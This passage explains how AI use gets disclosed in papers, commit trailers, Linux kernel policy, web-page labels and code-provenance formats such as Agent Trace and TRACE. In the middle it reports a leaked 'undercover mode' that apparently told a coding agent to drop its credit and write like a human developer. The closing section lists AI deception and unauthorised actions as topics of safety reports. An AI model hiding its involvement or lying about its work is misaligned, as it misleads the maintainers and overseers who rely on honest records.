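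A safe category for language editing would reduce the penalty for the most common use. If an author who used AI only to polish her prose expected to lose 1 instead of 4, her threshold would be 1.5 per cent. Researchers seem comfortable with the idea. Mirończuk cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90 per cent accepted AI editing and translation under at least some conditions. Mirończuk also cites a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to make disclosure of editing optional. However, if authors no longer have to mention editing, the remaining statements will describe heavier uses, and reviewers may judge them more harshly. Authors could also describe drafting as editing, and no detector can reliably distinguish the two.

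A mandatory section or form field would probably lead more authors to disclose AI use. An author could no longer leave the statement out, so she would have to tell the truth or lie, and an editor can punish a lie more easily than an omission. She would also stand out less if every paper had a statement. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 ICLR 2027 submissions. None reported using no AI, and 24 said that AI had done research work largely on its own. Some of the change since the 2026 conference must reflect greater use of AI, and the sample included only papers with the section, but these authors were evidently willing to disclose a lot when the conference required an answer.

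Spot checks would raise the chance of exposure, provided they didn't rely on AI detectors, which often misjudge people writing in a second language. An editor could instead ask a random sample of authors for drafts, code histories or chat records. If the editor checked one paper in ten and found half of the undisclosed uses in those papers, an author who hid AI use would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure, just enough to make disclosure worthwhile on these numbers.

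## Marking AI-written code in commit messages

A coding agent can write the statement of AI use for the programmer, whereas researchers have to write their own. Several agents add a line disclosing AI use to the commit message, which accompanies each change to a program. Whether the line appears depends largely on the default the agent's maker chose, and some programmers and projects don't want it.

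### Commits and trailers

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that stores a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is one saved set of changes, with an author, a date and a message explaining it. Suppose the programmer with the AI-written bug fix is repairing a calendar program that crashes when it opens an empty file. Her message might read:

```
Fix crash when the calendar file is empty

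The program assumed that every file had an entry.
Check the length before reading the first one.

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Maria Jones <maria@example.com>
```

The last two lines are commit trailers. Each has a name, a colon and a value, so software can find and count them. "LLM" stands for large language model. Signed-off-by is much older than AI coding tools. In Linux and many other projects, contributors add it to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. Another old trailer, Co-authored-by, credits a second person who worked on the change. The makers of several coding agents now use it to credit the agent.

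A mistake in a trailer is hard to correct. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, which include the message and the identifier of the commit before it. If someone edits an old message, that commit and every later one get new identifiers, which causes trouble for everyone with a copy of the project. Most projects therefore leave published messages alone.

A trailer also covers the whole commit. If the agent wrote nine lines of the fix and the programmer wrote one, "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't show who wrote which, though newer formats such as Agent Trace are designed to record authorship line by line. On GitHub, she would usually submit the fix in a pull request, a page where maintainers discuss a change before accepting or rejecting it. She can also disclose her AI use there in ordinary sentences.

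### How much the tool's default matters

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025. Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5 per cent explicitly credited it with helping, compared with 9.0 per cent of those that mentioned GitHub's Copilot.

Much of this gap probably comes from the tools' defaults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a Co-authored-by line to its commits unless the user turns this off. Copilot began as an autocomplete tool, and programmers who accepted its suggestions normally wrote their own commit messages. Programmers may also feel that an agent that writes an entire change deserves more credit than a program that finishes their lines. A message can also mention Copilot for an unrelated reason, such as a change to its settings file, which would lower Copilot's rate.

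The paper also reports AI use in 95.2 per cent of its commits. This figure doesn't measure how common AI use is, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "AI generated". The search could not find commits where programmers used AI without mentioning it, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of AI-assisted commits mention AI either. GitHub returned at most 1,000 results per search term, which further limited the sample for popular tools.

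Explicit credit to AI rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40 per cent of the sample by late 2025. Claude Code became generally available in May 2025 and wrote the credit itself, which explains the rise at least as well as Kraishan's interpretation that programmers' norms were changing.

Counts of other traces show how misleading trailers can be as a measure of which agents people use. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 for signs of various agents. Some agents show up mainly in commits and others in the names of branches, which are separate lines of work within a project:

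| Agent | Matches for its main co-author name or address | Matches for its branch names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million | 20,700 |
| Copilot | 190,000 | 338,000 |
| OpenAI's Codex | 305 | 2.1 million |

Anyone who counted only co-author lines would conclude that hardly anybody used Codex. Autocomplete is even harder to detect, because code a programmer accepts in her editor usually looks the same in the repository as code she typed.

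A default can produce millions of disclosures without any rule requiring them. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) gathered 7.8 million commits that carried Claude's default co-author trailer. They used the trailers to determine when each of 5,346 developers started using Claude Code. In the month of a developer's first marked commit, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by an average of 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. Quispe and Xu caution that some developers may have started using the agent because they were already beginning a project in an unfamiliar language.

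These economists rely on the trailer, though its designers probably did not have them in mind. Their method depends on the trailer being on by default, because a developer who turned it off from the start would look like someone who had never used the agent.

### Copilot's false credits in VS Code

In spring 2026 Microsoft also tried crediting Copilot by default. In March it had added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that put "Co-authored-by: Copilot" on commits containing AI-generated code. The setting was off by default until 16 April, when the VS Code team changed the default to "all", the broadest option, without a release note or any other notice to users, according to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*. Under "all", accepting one autocomplete suggestion was enough for Copilot to be listed as a co-author.

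VS Code then began crediting Copilot for commits it had no part in. Some developers got the trailer even though they had disabled the editor's AI features. They could not delete it before committing because the editor added it after they last saw the message. One developer threw away a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one by hand, and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

The label could harm users at work. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who worried about appearing to use an AI tool that an employer had not approved. Dmitriy Vasyura, the team member who had approved the change, apologised on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site. He wrote that the team had wanted to support a feature that some customers expected and many similar tools had, and that he had not reviewed the change carefully enough. The team set the default back to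 off and corrected the faulty detection, with both fixes due in version 1.119.

Even a modest error rate would have made the labels hard to trust. Suppose a company's programmers make 1,000 commits in a month, 200 of them with Copilot's help. The editor labels all 200 correctly, but it also labels one in ten of the other 800, so 80 of the 280 labels, or 29 per cent, are wrong. A manager who sees a label can't be sure the programmer used Copilot, and a programmer who broke the company's rules can say the editor added the label by mistake. If programmers had to type the line themselves, hardly any labels would be false, because few people would credit Copilot by accident.

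Default-on settings seemed safer for statements of fact than for requests such as Do Not Track, but the VS Code episode shows that this depends heavily on accurate detection. An agent that writes and commits a change has a record of its own work, while an editor has to infer AI use from a mixture of typing, pasting and accepted suggestions.

Switching the setting off stopped the false labels but also most of the true ones. Microsoft could instead have kept it on only for code that an agent had written, and shown programmers the trailer while they could still remove it. Some people would have deleted accurate labels, but readers would have had more reason to believe the rest. But after the April change, many users would probably have objected to any version that was on by default.

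Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, credits itself by default, but the company also built a way to remove the credit. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, which a spokesperson attributed to human error, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The code contained an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees' contributions to public repositories. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the mode told the agent to leave out co-author lines and any mention of Claude or Anthropic, so that a commit would carry no sign of the agent's activity. *Claude Code Source Leak*, published by Kilo, which has a competing agent, reports two interpretations. Some programmers thought the mode mainly kept internal project names and unreleased models out of public history. Critics pointed to an instruction to write messages "as a human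 developer would", and thought the agent was impersonating one. Secrecy explains why the mode removed model names, but a line such as "Assisted-by: LLM" would have protected those names without hiding the use of AI. Anthropic may have found it easier to ban every mention than to decide which ones were safe. A maintainer who relied on Claude's usual trailer to identify AI-written code would have taken such a contribution for human work.

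### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by rule

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who can edit the messages before adding the patches to the project's history. In August 2025 the developers were still debating which trailer should mark AI use. LWN reported that David Alan Gilbert wanted a new one, Generated-by, which would also cover older tools such as Coccinelle, which makes systematic edits to code. Sasha Levin preferred the existing Co-developed-by. That trailer normally requires a Signed-off-by line, but Levin stressed that an AI should not add one.

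They settled on Assisted-by. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had doubted that AI use needed its own trailer, but he merged the new rules on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and they shipped with Linux 7.0. The rules gave this example:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The line names the agent, the model version and two specialised analysis tools. AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by line. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin had promised to put a policy in writing without committing to enforce it.

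At first, the kernel's own software discouraged people from following the rule. In March, Van Assche (2026) wrote to the kernel's mailing list that checkpatch, a script contributors run to find mistakes in their patches, gave a warning about the new trailer. An automated check can be a strong way to enforce a rule, but this one warned only the contributors who disclosed their AI use.

### "Free advertising"

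On 1 July the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like a free advertising platform for AI companies. He saw no use for the model names and would have preferred to drop the rule, because most people outside the core group of contributors were ignoring it. The shorter line would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care with AI-generated code.

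Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied ten minutes later that he recalled two reasons for naming the model (Corbet, 2026). Developers could find the commits a model might have affected if a court ruled that its output infringed copyright, or if it was found to introduce a particular type of security flaw often. He did not know whether either reason would ever prove useful.

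The case for naming the model resembles the case for listing component versions in a software bill of materials, since a developer who sees only "LLM" can't pick out the work of a faulty model. But security researchers often find flaws in particular versions of libraries, whereas the kernel developers had no example of a flaw they could trace to one model. For a reviewer deciding how carefully to read a patch, "LLM" is nearly as useful as the model's name. It is less useful to researchers, since a study like the one by Quispe and Xu depends on knowing which agent the developer used.

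Corbet also reported that 706 commits in 7.2-rc1, the first test version of Linux 7.2, had an Assisted-by trailer, or about 5 per cent of the total. Nobody knows how many commits involved AI, so the compliance rate is unclear. It would be about 50 per cent if AI helped with a tenth of all commits, but only 10 per cent if AI helped with half of them. Corbet thought the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful".

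When Corbet circulated a version of Brauner's change on 22 July, he reported that at least one maintainer removed Assisted-by lines before applying patches (*[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Corbet, 2026). The 5 per cent figure therefore leaves out any contributor whose maintainer deleted the line. Corbet asked whether the shorter format would be enough to end the practice. Picture platforms also remove Content Credentials, though often as a side effect of compression rather than on purpose, as the maintainer did.

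Several developers approved the change, and others suggested alternatives. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught his agent to record what it had done, in lines such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This gives a reviewer more useful information than a model name does, since AI-written tests and an AI-written design need different checks. Another suggestion on the list was to abolish the kernel-wide rule and let the maintainers of each part of the kernel set their own. The records of syzbot, an automated testing service for the kernel, also include a patch that deletes the rule entirely.

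By September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document asked for "Assisted-by: LLM". The change addresses the complaint about advertising, but it may also remove one of the few incentives for vendors to include the line. An AI company gets publicity when its agent signs millions of commits with a product name, but not when the agent signs them with "LLM".

Much of the kernel's document is addressed to AI assistants, which gives the project another way to get the line written. It tells an assistant that fixes a bug to read the rules, confirm that the bug is real, test the fix, add an Assisted-by line, and let a person send the fix. If a contributor's agent follows these instructions, disclosure takes her no effort, whatever the vendor's default.

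### What happens to contributors who disclose

Linux kernel contributors have some reason not to disclose AI use. Maintainers may treat AI-assisted patches like any others, but they may also demand extra testing, review them at lower priority or reject them without a detailed review, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. These powers are sensible for overworked maintainers, but they amount to a written penalty for disclosure. A contributor who omits the disclosure faces little risk as long as nobody checks.

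On GitHub generally, the penalty for disclosure seems mild. Kraishan found that commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23 per cent more questions and 21 per cent more comments than others in the sample, while the responses stayed neutral in tone. But programmers who expected a hostile reception may have left the credit out, so the study may mostly show how friendlier projects respond.

The kernel's developers also don't seem to make much use of the trailers collectively. When the second test version of Linux 7.3 was unusually large, Torvalds joked that everyone would blame AI. TNW counted 615 commits in it and noted that somebody could check by counting the Assisted-by lines, but nobody had published a figure. Such a count would understate AI use, because the rules exempt trivial uses of tools. It would also miss many bugs that AI found and people fixed. In August Torvalds had attributed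 the large number of fixes in another test version partly to AI tools that review code.

Debian, an operating system that combines the kernel with thousands of other programs, chose a looser policy. Its developers considered eight proposals and voted from 15 to 28 August, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that they rejected a ban on language models and adopted a text that encourages disclosure without requiring it. Because the kernel's rule has little enforcement, the two policies may have similar effects.

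People are least likely to disclose AI use where it is banned. Gentoo, another version of Linux, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024. An Assisted-by line on a patch would give Gentoo's maintainers a reason to reject it, so anyone who knowingly breaks the rule will leave the line out.

### What projects ask for

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined the contribution guidelines of 1,000 of the most popular GitHub repositories and found 118 with a policy on AI. Of these, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted work and 22 per cent discouraged or banned it. They classed 51 per cent as requiring disclosure, which slightly overstates the share because one of their examples, the policy of the software framework Electron, only encourages disclosure.

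Many policies leave contributors to decide how much AI use is worth mentioning, because they ask for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the code, or when the contributor used it "meaningfully". The policy of the terminal program Ghostty is much clearer. It asks contributors to disclose any AI use, including the tool and the extent of its help. Four projects explicitly waive disclosure. The database project ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard, and the maintainers of goose, itself a coding agent, write that it would be odd if a contributor hadn't used AI.

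Projects can also give instructions directly to the agents. Many now keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the repository, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. In October 2026 Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories for these files and found at least one in 26.3 per cent. The files disagree about AI credit:

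| Files with rules on | Require AI credit or disclosure (%) | Prohibit it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Pull-request descriptions | 5.7 | 1.9 |

Maintainers may want to know about AI use while reviewing a change but see no reason to keep a product's name in the permanent history. That would explain the pattern, but it is a guess, because the rules on commits and pull requests mostly come from different repositories, and about three-quarters of all instructions in the files give no reason.

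The defaults probably affect the figures for commit messages as well. Maintainers who are happy with Claude Code's co-author line don't need a rule, because the agent adds the line by default, while those who dislike it have to write a prohibition. So the higher share of prohibitions doesn't show that most maintainers oppose the credit. One vendor's default dominates the record. Among repositories that had agent instructions and at least one AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88 per cent had a Claude marker.

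The percentages in the table are also less exact than they look. Claude Haiku, a small language model, sorted the rules into categories, and Zarzycki did not correct the percentages for its errors. He checked 60 statements and accepted most of the details the model had extracted, but his label for a statement's broad subject matched the models' labels at most about half the time. The check didn't establish how often the model mistook a prohibition for a requirement. The sample includes only repositories with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so less popular projects may have different rules.

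A comparison of scientific software projects suggests that asking for disclosure has some effect. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, measured disclosure from January to September 2026 in projects for programming quantum computers and in other scientific projects written in Python:

| | Quantum projects | Other scientific Python projects |
|---|---|---|
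| Pull requests that disclose AI use (median project) | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Commits that disclose AI use (median project) | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Projects whose pull-request form asks about AI | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

In the group where every project's pull request form asks about AI use, the disclosure rate is about ten times the other group's in pull requests, but less than three times in commits, which the form doesn't cover. Disclosure was also more common at journals and conferences that gave authors a set place for a statement. But there are so few projects that other differences between the two groups could account for much of the gap, and rates varied more within each group than between them.

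Actual AI use is probably far higher than any of these rates. Li and colleagues also report a survey in which 715 of 917 respondents used AI for quantum tasks, although many may never have contributed to the projects in the table. The count of commits is also too low, because it includes only attribution lines and misses AI use that a programmer described in a sentence.

Disclosure in some projects also depends on very few people. Among projects with at least five disclosed commits, a single contributor accounted for up to 97 per cent of a project's disclosed commits. If that person's agent adds the disclosure line automatically, changing one setting could stop nearly all of the project's disclosures.

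## Competing formats for labelling web pages and lines of code

A commit trailer covers a whole change, even if the agent wrote nine lines of it and the programmer wrote one. A single label on a web page has the same problem when a publisher puts an AI-written summary next to a reporter's article. Since 2023, engineers and companies have proposed several formats for labelling AI content on web pages and in code, and some of these can label each part separately. There is little evidence so far that anyone acts on the labels.

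### Three ways to label a web page

Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation that its reporters wrote without AI, with an AI-written summary in a box beside it. Three proposed formats would each put the label in a different place.

The first is a header, one of the lines of information that a server sends to the browser before the page itself. Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, proposes one called AI-Disclosure with four possible values. A site would send "none" if it used no AI, "ai-modified" if AI helped with human work, "ai-originated" if AI wrote the core and a person then reviewed or edited it, and "machine-generated" if AI wrote the text with little or no human review. The site could also name the model, its provider and the reviewer. For the newspaper's page, the server would send:

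```
AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-modified
```

Abaris counts AI summaries of human-written text as "ai-modified", so that label is accurate for a page with a human-written investigation and an AI summary. But the header covers the whole page, so a reader can't tell whether AI wrote the summary or polished the investigation.

The second format is a meta tag, a line of information at the top of the page's code. Issue 9479 on the discussion site of WHATWG, the browser makers' group that maintains the HTML standard, proposes an AI meta tag. Authors who can edit a page but not the server's settings would find the tag easier to add than a header. Like the header, however, the tag gives the newspaper only one label for the whole page.

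David Weekly, a technologist who used to represent the bank Capital One at W3C, proposed the third format in January 2026. Weekly (2026) wants authors to be able to add an attribute called ai-disclosure to any element of a page, such as a paragraph or a box. The newspaper could then label the two texts separately:

```
<article ai-disclosure="none"> The investigation </article>
<aside ai-disclosure="ai-generated"> The summary </aside>
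```

The other two values are "ai-assisted" and "autonomous", which is for text that nobody reviewed. According to Search Engine Journal, Weekly counted at least 42 commenters on the WHATWG issue who wanted to label individual sections, which neither older proposal allows.

Even the attribute can't label everything. When Weekly and Abaris presented their work in March, a participant asked about picture descriptions that AI writes on the fly for blind readers. These are often inaccurate, so a label would be useful. But pages usually store the description in an attribute of the picture, and a note in W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026) points out that an attribute can't have attributes of its own.

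None of the three labels is signed, so a site that used AI can write "none" as easily as one that didn't. Abaris acknowledges this in the draft, writing that a missing header implies nothing about AI use. He adds that software must not base security decisions on the header, because anyone between the server and the reader can change it on an unsecured connection.

### Who is behind the web proposals

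Abaris wrote the AI disclosure header alone and posted it as an individual, although OODA Loop's *Internet standards body proposes new header field disclosing AI* credited it to the IETF. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft on the IETF's site, and each draft expires within six months unless its author replaces it. The first version, posted in April 2025, lapsed that November. The revision of January 2026 had an expiry date of 3 August, and there is no sign of a third version.

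The file name of an IETF draft shows whether a working group has adopted it. The disclosure header's draft, "draft-abaris-aicdh", still carries its author's name. When a working group adopts a draft, "ietf" replaces the author's name, as in "draft-ietf-aipref-attach". That draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, by Illyes and Thomson (2026) of Google and Mozilla, also describes a header about AI and is on the track to becoming a formal standard. But its header lets a site state how others may use its content with AI, not whether AI made the content.

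Drafts from individuals can still succeed, as security.txt did after more than four years and many revisions. The AI-Disclosure header has had one revision, and its example mistakenly separates the fields with semicolons instead of the commas used in the syntax it builds on. A strict program would therefore read the model and provider as details of the mode instead of as separate fields.

The press made a similar mistake about the HTML attribute. Tech Edition's *Google explores a new way for Chrome to label AI-generated content* attributed it to Google because it had an entry on Chrome Platform Status, a site that lists possible features for the browser. Gizchina's *Google Wants to Tell You if a Human or a Robot Wrote* (2026) did the same. The attribute was Weekly's proposal, and he had linked to the entry when he announced it. The entry did not commit Google to anything.

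In January, Weekly also asked for the views of Mozilla and of WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine. Neither appears to have taken a position. WebKit's *Standards Positions* counts only a formal label on the request as a position, so a friendly comment from an engineer would not be enough.

Weekly and Abaris now work together. In February they helped start a W3C community group, which needed only five supporters, and W3C lists them as its chairs. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* says that hosting such a group does not imply endorsement. The group held its first call in May, and W3C's archive of its mailing list has just 15 messages from February to July. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure CG Monthly Meeting* (2026), members were due to vote on 5 October on a final report. Approval would not make the report a W3C standard.

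### Why would a publisher add a label?

Fabien Gandon, who chaired the March meeting, asked Weekly what incentive anyone would have to adopt the labels, since many good annotation formats had failed for lack of one. Weekly mentioned readers' trust, legal compliance and perhaps a boost in visibility. Weekly had told Gandon in an earlier email that the incentives were more obvious for readers than for publishers.

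Gandon cited PICS, a W3C format from the 1990s for rating web pages, as a precedent for the visibility boost. He said it did better than P3P because it helped pages get indexed. But sites had an incentive to use P3P too, since Internet Explorer blocked some cookies without it, and site operators responded by pasting in false codes. If search engines ranked pages higher for carrying an unsigned AI label, many sites would presumably label everything "none".

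Search engines could also penalize pages for honest labels. In his 2023 proposal, *I wish to propose a META tag for AI Generated content*, Richard Monahan wrote that publishers greatly feared search penalties for using AI. He also wanted search engines to consider the tag when judging a page's value, which would give publishers with that fear a reason to leave it out.

Weekly also cites Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, but that article requires the AI system's provider to mark the output. The newspaper doesn't have to label a summary that it has reviewed and takes responsibility for. The law doesn't require any of these three formats, and it took effect two months before the community group's planned vote.

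Publishers who want to comply may not know which value to choose. One participant at the March meeting asked how to classify a memo that AI had written from someone's rough notes. Weekly agreed that the line between "ai-assisted" and "ai-generated" was probably the fuzziest part of the proposal. Another participant thought "none" looked like a refusal to disclose. Someone else asked about text taken straight from a database or sensor. Weekly suggested "autonomous", which would put a weather reading in the same category as an unreviewed AI essay.

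Weekly expects AI to help with all web content within a few years. If he is right, the label "none" will fall out of use and readers will learn very little from "ai-assisted". The labels would then be useful mainly for showing whether a person had reviewed the text. Readers may care more about that than about whether AI was used, but it is no easier to verify.

### Agent Trace: labelling code line by line

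Agent Trace, which the code-editor company Cursor published in January 2026, records which lines of a program came from AI. For the calendar fix, with nine lines by the agent and one by the programmer, a simplified record might read:

```
File:         src/calendar.py
Revision:     a1b2c3...
Lines 10-18:  AI, model name, link to the conversation
Line 19:      human
```

The record can also classify lines as "mixed", if a person edited AI code or AI edited a person's, or "unknown". The link leads to the conversation in which the programmer asked for the change, so a reviewer could read the request. In one example record in Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), the links point to Cursor's servers. A maintainer on another project may not be able to open such links, and they could stop working if Cursor deletes its logs.

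Line numbers shift as people add code above, so Agent Trace uses the numbers as they stood at the recorded revision. To find out who wrote a line today, a program would:

1. use Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed the line
2. look up the trace record for that commit
3. find the range that contains the line.

This works as long as commits keep their identifiers, but programmers often tidy up their history before sharing it. In a rebase, Git copies a series of commits onto a newer version of the project and gives each copy a new identifier. Some projects also squash all the commits in a pull request into one. After either operation, the trace record refers to a commit that is no longer in the project's history, so the second step fails. It can also fail if a formatting tool re-indents the nine AI lines, because "blame" then returns the formatting commit, which may have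 no record.

Cursor deliberately lets other developers decide where to store the records and how to handle rebases and merges. The format offers a hash of each range of lines, which software can use to recognise the lines if they move, but not if someone edits them.

The format also requires little. A record must have a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files with line ranges, but it doesn't have to name the revision. If it doesn't, a reader can't tell which version of the file "lines 10 to 18" refers to. CycloneDX has a similar weakness, since a software bill of materials can be valid without listing any components.

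Agent Trace seems to have developed slowly. At the end of January, Cursor's repository contained two commits and some sample code for connecting the format to Cursor and Claude Code. On 22 November the specification was still the January draft, version 0.1.0, and the question of how to handle rebases was unresolved.

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw "early signals of adoption" in April. It named two coding agents that supported the format, Cline and OpenCode, and the tool Git AI. It did not say how many programmers had switched the feature on or how many projects kept the records. By contrast, Robbes and colleagues found 2.7 million matches for Claude Code's co-author line on GitHub. That line is much cruder, but the agent writes it by default and it needs no extra storage.

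### Keeping the record with the code

A team that adopts Agent Trace has to choose where to keep its records, and each option has a drawback. A file in the repository travels with the code, but a record in it can't include the identifier of the commit it is part of, because adding the identifier would change it. Git can attach notes to a commit afterwards, but it doesn't share notes or carry them through a rebase unless someone configures it to. A separate database avoids both problems, but outsiders may not have access to it.

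A rival format called git-creep keeps all its information in the commit message, in up to 18 trailers with names such as AI-Tool and AI-Session-Id. A script adds the trailers as Git prepares the message, and if the script fails, the commit goes ahead without them. The software project attested-delivery adopted the format in June 2026 and explained its reasons in *AI Provenance via git-creep Trailers Injected into SLSA externalParameters* (2026).

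| | Where the record goes | What it covers | After a rebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Each tool decides | Ranges of lines | Each tool decides |
| git-creep | Up to 18 trailers in the message | Whole commit | Stays with the message |
| Assisted-by | One trailer in the message | Whole commit | Stays with the message |

Agent Trace has a well-known company behind it and Assisted-by has the Linux kernel. There is much less sign of backing for git-creep.

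Git-creep usefully gives each record of AI use a weight based on the evidence for it. The weight is 1.00 if the coding tool itself reported the use, 0.50 if the programmer said she had pasted in code from a chatbot, and 0.25 if software only detected what looked like a paste. Microsoft's code editor credited Copilot in the same way whether a programmer had accepted a suggestion or the editor had wrongly guessed that AI was used. With weights, readers would have known which credits were based on guesses, although these particular numbers look arbitrary.

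attested-delivery considered Assisted-by a valid minimal choice but rejected it because it had no weight, session identifier or signature. The project wants to compare failure rates for different kinds of AI use, so it needs more detail than a kernel reviewer does. The Linux kernel's developers, meanwhile, had trouble getting contributors to add even one line. A script reduces that effort, but attested-delivery expects the trailers to be missing wherever a programmer hasn't installed it.

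It is unclear how Git AI relates to Agent Trace. Thoughtworks says Git AI implements Agent Trace, while attested-delivery lists the two among at least four incompatible formats. They could both be right if Git AI has its own format and can also write Agent Trace records. Either way, a team can't safely assume that two tools "supporting" Agent Trace can read each other's records.

### TRACE and its 135,000 downloads

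TRACE, which is unrelated to the similarly named Agent Trace, records what an AI agent ran instead of what it wrote. The company OPAQUE developed the format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governing it.

Suppose a hospital lets an insurer's agent process patients' claims, provided that it runs approved software and sends no records elsewhere. TRACE relies on processors that can run a program in a protected area of memory. The processor calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the insurer can't read. The hospital can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved version. A TRACE record combines this evidence with the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used.

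This is much stronger evidence than a website's unsigned "none", but it can't show that the agent decided a claim correctly or that the policies were sensible.

The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE from PyPI, the main public library of Python software, within ten weeks of its introduction in June. Downloads are a poor count of users, though, because automated systems often install the same package again each time they test a program. A company whose tests did this 50 times a day would account for 3,500 downloads in ten weeks, and 39 such companies would account for the whole figure. Even someone who chooses to install the package may try it once and never produce a record that anyone checks.

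The Linux Foundation's involvement is also weak evidence that people use the format. It means no single company controls the format, which should reassure competitors considering it. But the foundation also backs SPDX, a format for software bills of materials, and few popular open-source projects deliberately publish a software bill of materials in any format.

The announcement names no customer that requires TRACE records and no auditor that accepts them. However, TRACE's backers have a better reason to promote it than most supporters of web labels do. AMD and Intel make processors with the protection TRACE needs, and could sell more of them if buyers started asking for the records. A purchase condition like the hospital's would be much better evidence of adoption than another 100,000 downloads.

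### Do competing formats hold each other back?

Competition can keep every format too small to be worth adopting. In one of Ozment and Schechter's examples, nobody gains by adopting a technology until 9 per cent of others have. Suppose 15 per cent of websites label AI content, split equally between three incompatible formats. Each format has only 5 per cent, so none attracts new users, although a single format with all 15 per cent would keep growing.

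A shared vocabulary could solve this by letting software treat the three as one. Weekly chose values that match the header's closely, and both sets correspond roughly to the IPTC terms that image generators use:

| How the text was made | Header | Attribute | IPTC term |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person alone | none | none | Digital creation |
| By a person with AI help | ai-modified | ai-assisted | Composite with trained algorithmic media |
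| By AI, then reviewed | ai-originated | ai-generated | Trained algorithmic media |
| By AI, with no review | machine-generated | autonomous | Trained algorithmic media |

The IPTC column follows the choices of a blogger who commented on Eden's *Metadata for AI Generated Outputs*. He already labels his posts this way through schema.org, an existing vocabulary for describing web pages to software, without needing a browser maker's permission. The developers of Drupal, a free publishing system, also plan to use the IPTC terms in a labelling module, according to Drupal's *[Meta] ai_disclosure*. These terms may therefore spread faster than either new format, but they don't show whether anyone reviewed the text.

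Even the two closest vocabularies don't match exactly. If the newspaper moved its AI summary to a separate page, the header would label it "ai-modified", because a human wrote the source. The example in Weekly's proposal, which Eden reproduces, labels such a summary "ai-generated". A program that used the table to translate between the formats would mislabel one of the most common cases.

For web pages, the lack of software that reads the labels is a bigger problem than the number of formats. A site can easily add all three labels, and Weekly and Abaris are already cooperating, but neither browsers nor search engines have committed to using the labels. AI companies are perhaps the most likely to use them, because training on AI-written text can make models worse and their crawlers could use the labels to skip it. But a publisher that didn't want AI companies to train on its articles would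 then have an incentive to label human writing "machine-generated", and nothing in these formats would prevent that.

The most likely readers of code labels are the teams that write them. The attested-delivery project plans to use its trailers in its own failure statistics, so it can benefit even if no other project adopts git-creep. Competing formats do little harm to such teams, but they would matter to anyone comparing code from many projects.

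A small programming community could also agree on one format and build it into its shared tools. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* suggests this for the programming language OCaml. Editors would show the label when a programmer hovers over a piece of code, and the documentation would include it. The package manager, which chooses the components a program needs, could prefer packages with human-reviewed code.

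That last feature would make software a relying party, so nobody would have to remember to check the label. It would also make the disclosure penalty automatic, because an author who admitted that nobody had reviewed her AI-written package would lose users. The package manager would have to rank unlabelled packages no higher than hers, or she would do better to omit the label. But at first nearly every package would be unlabelled, including many that people had written and reviewed with care.

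## Safety reports from frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish reports on the harm their models could do and how they try to prevent it. These reports were voluntary at first, but California and the European Union now require some of them. A programmer who labels her code as AI-written knows that it is, but a frontier developer often has to give its judgement on a question that nobody can yet answer with confidence, such as whether its model would deceive the people overseeing it.

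### What the reports cover

Four subjects matter most for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend:

- dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network
- signs of deception or unauthorised action, such as lying about finished work or using a password without permission
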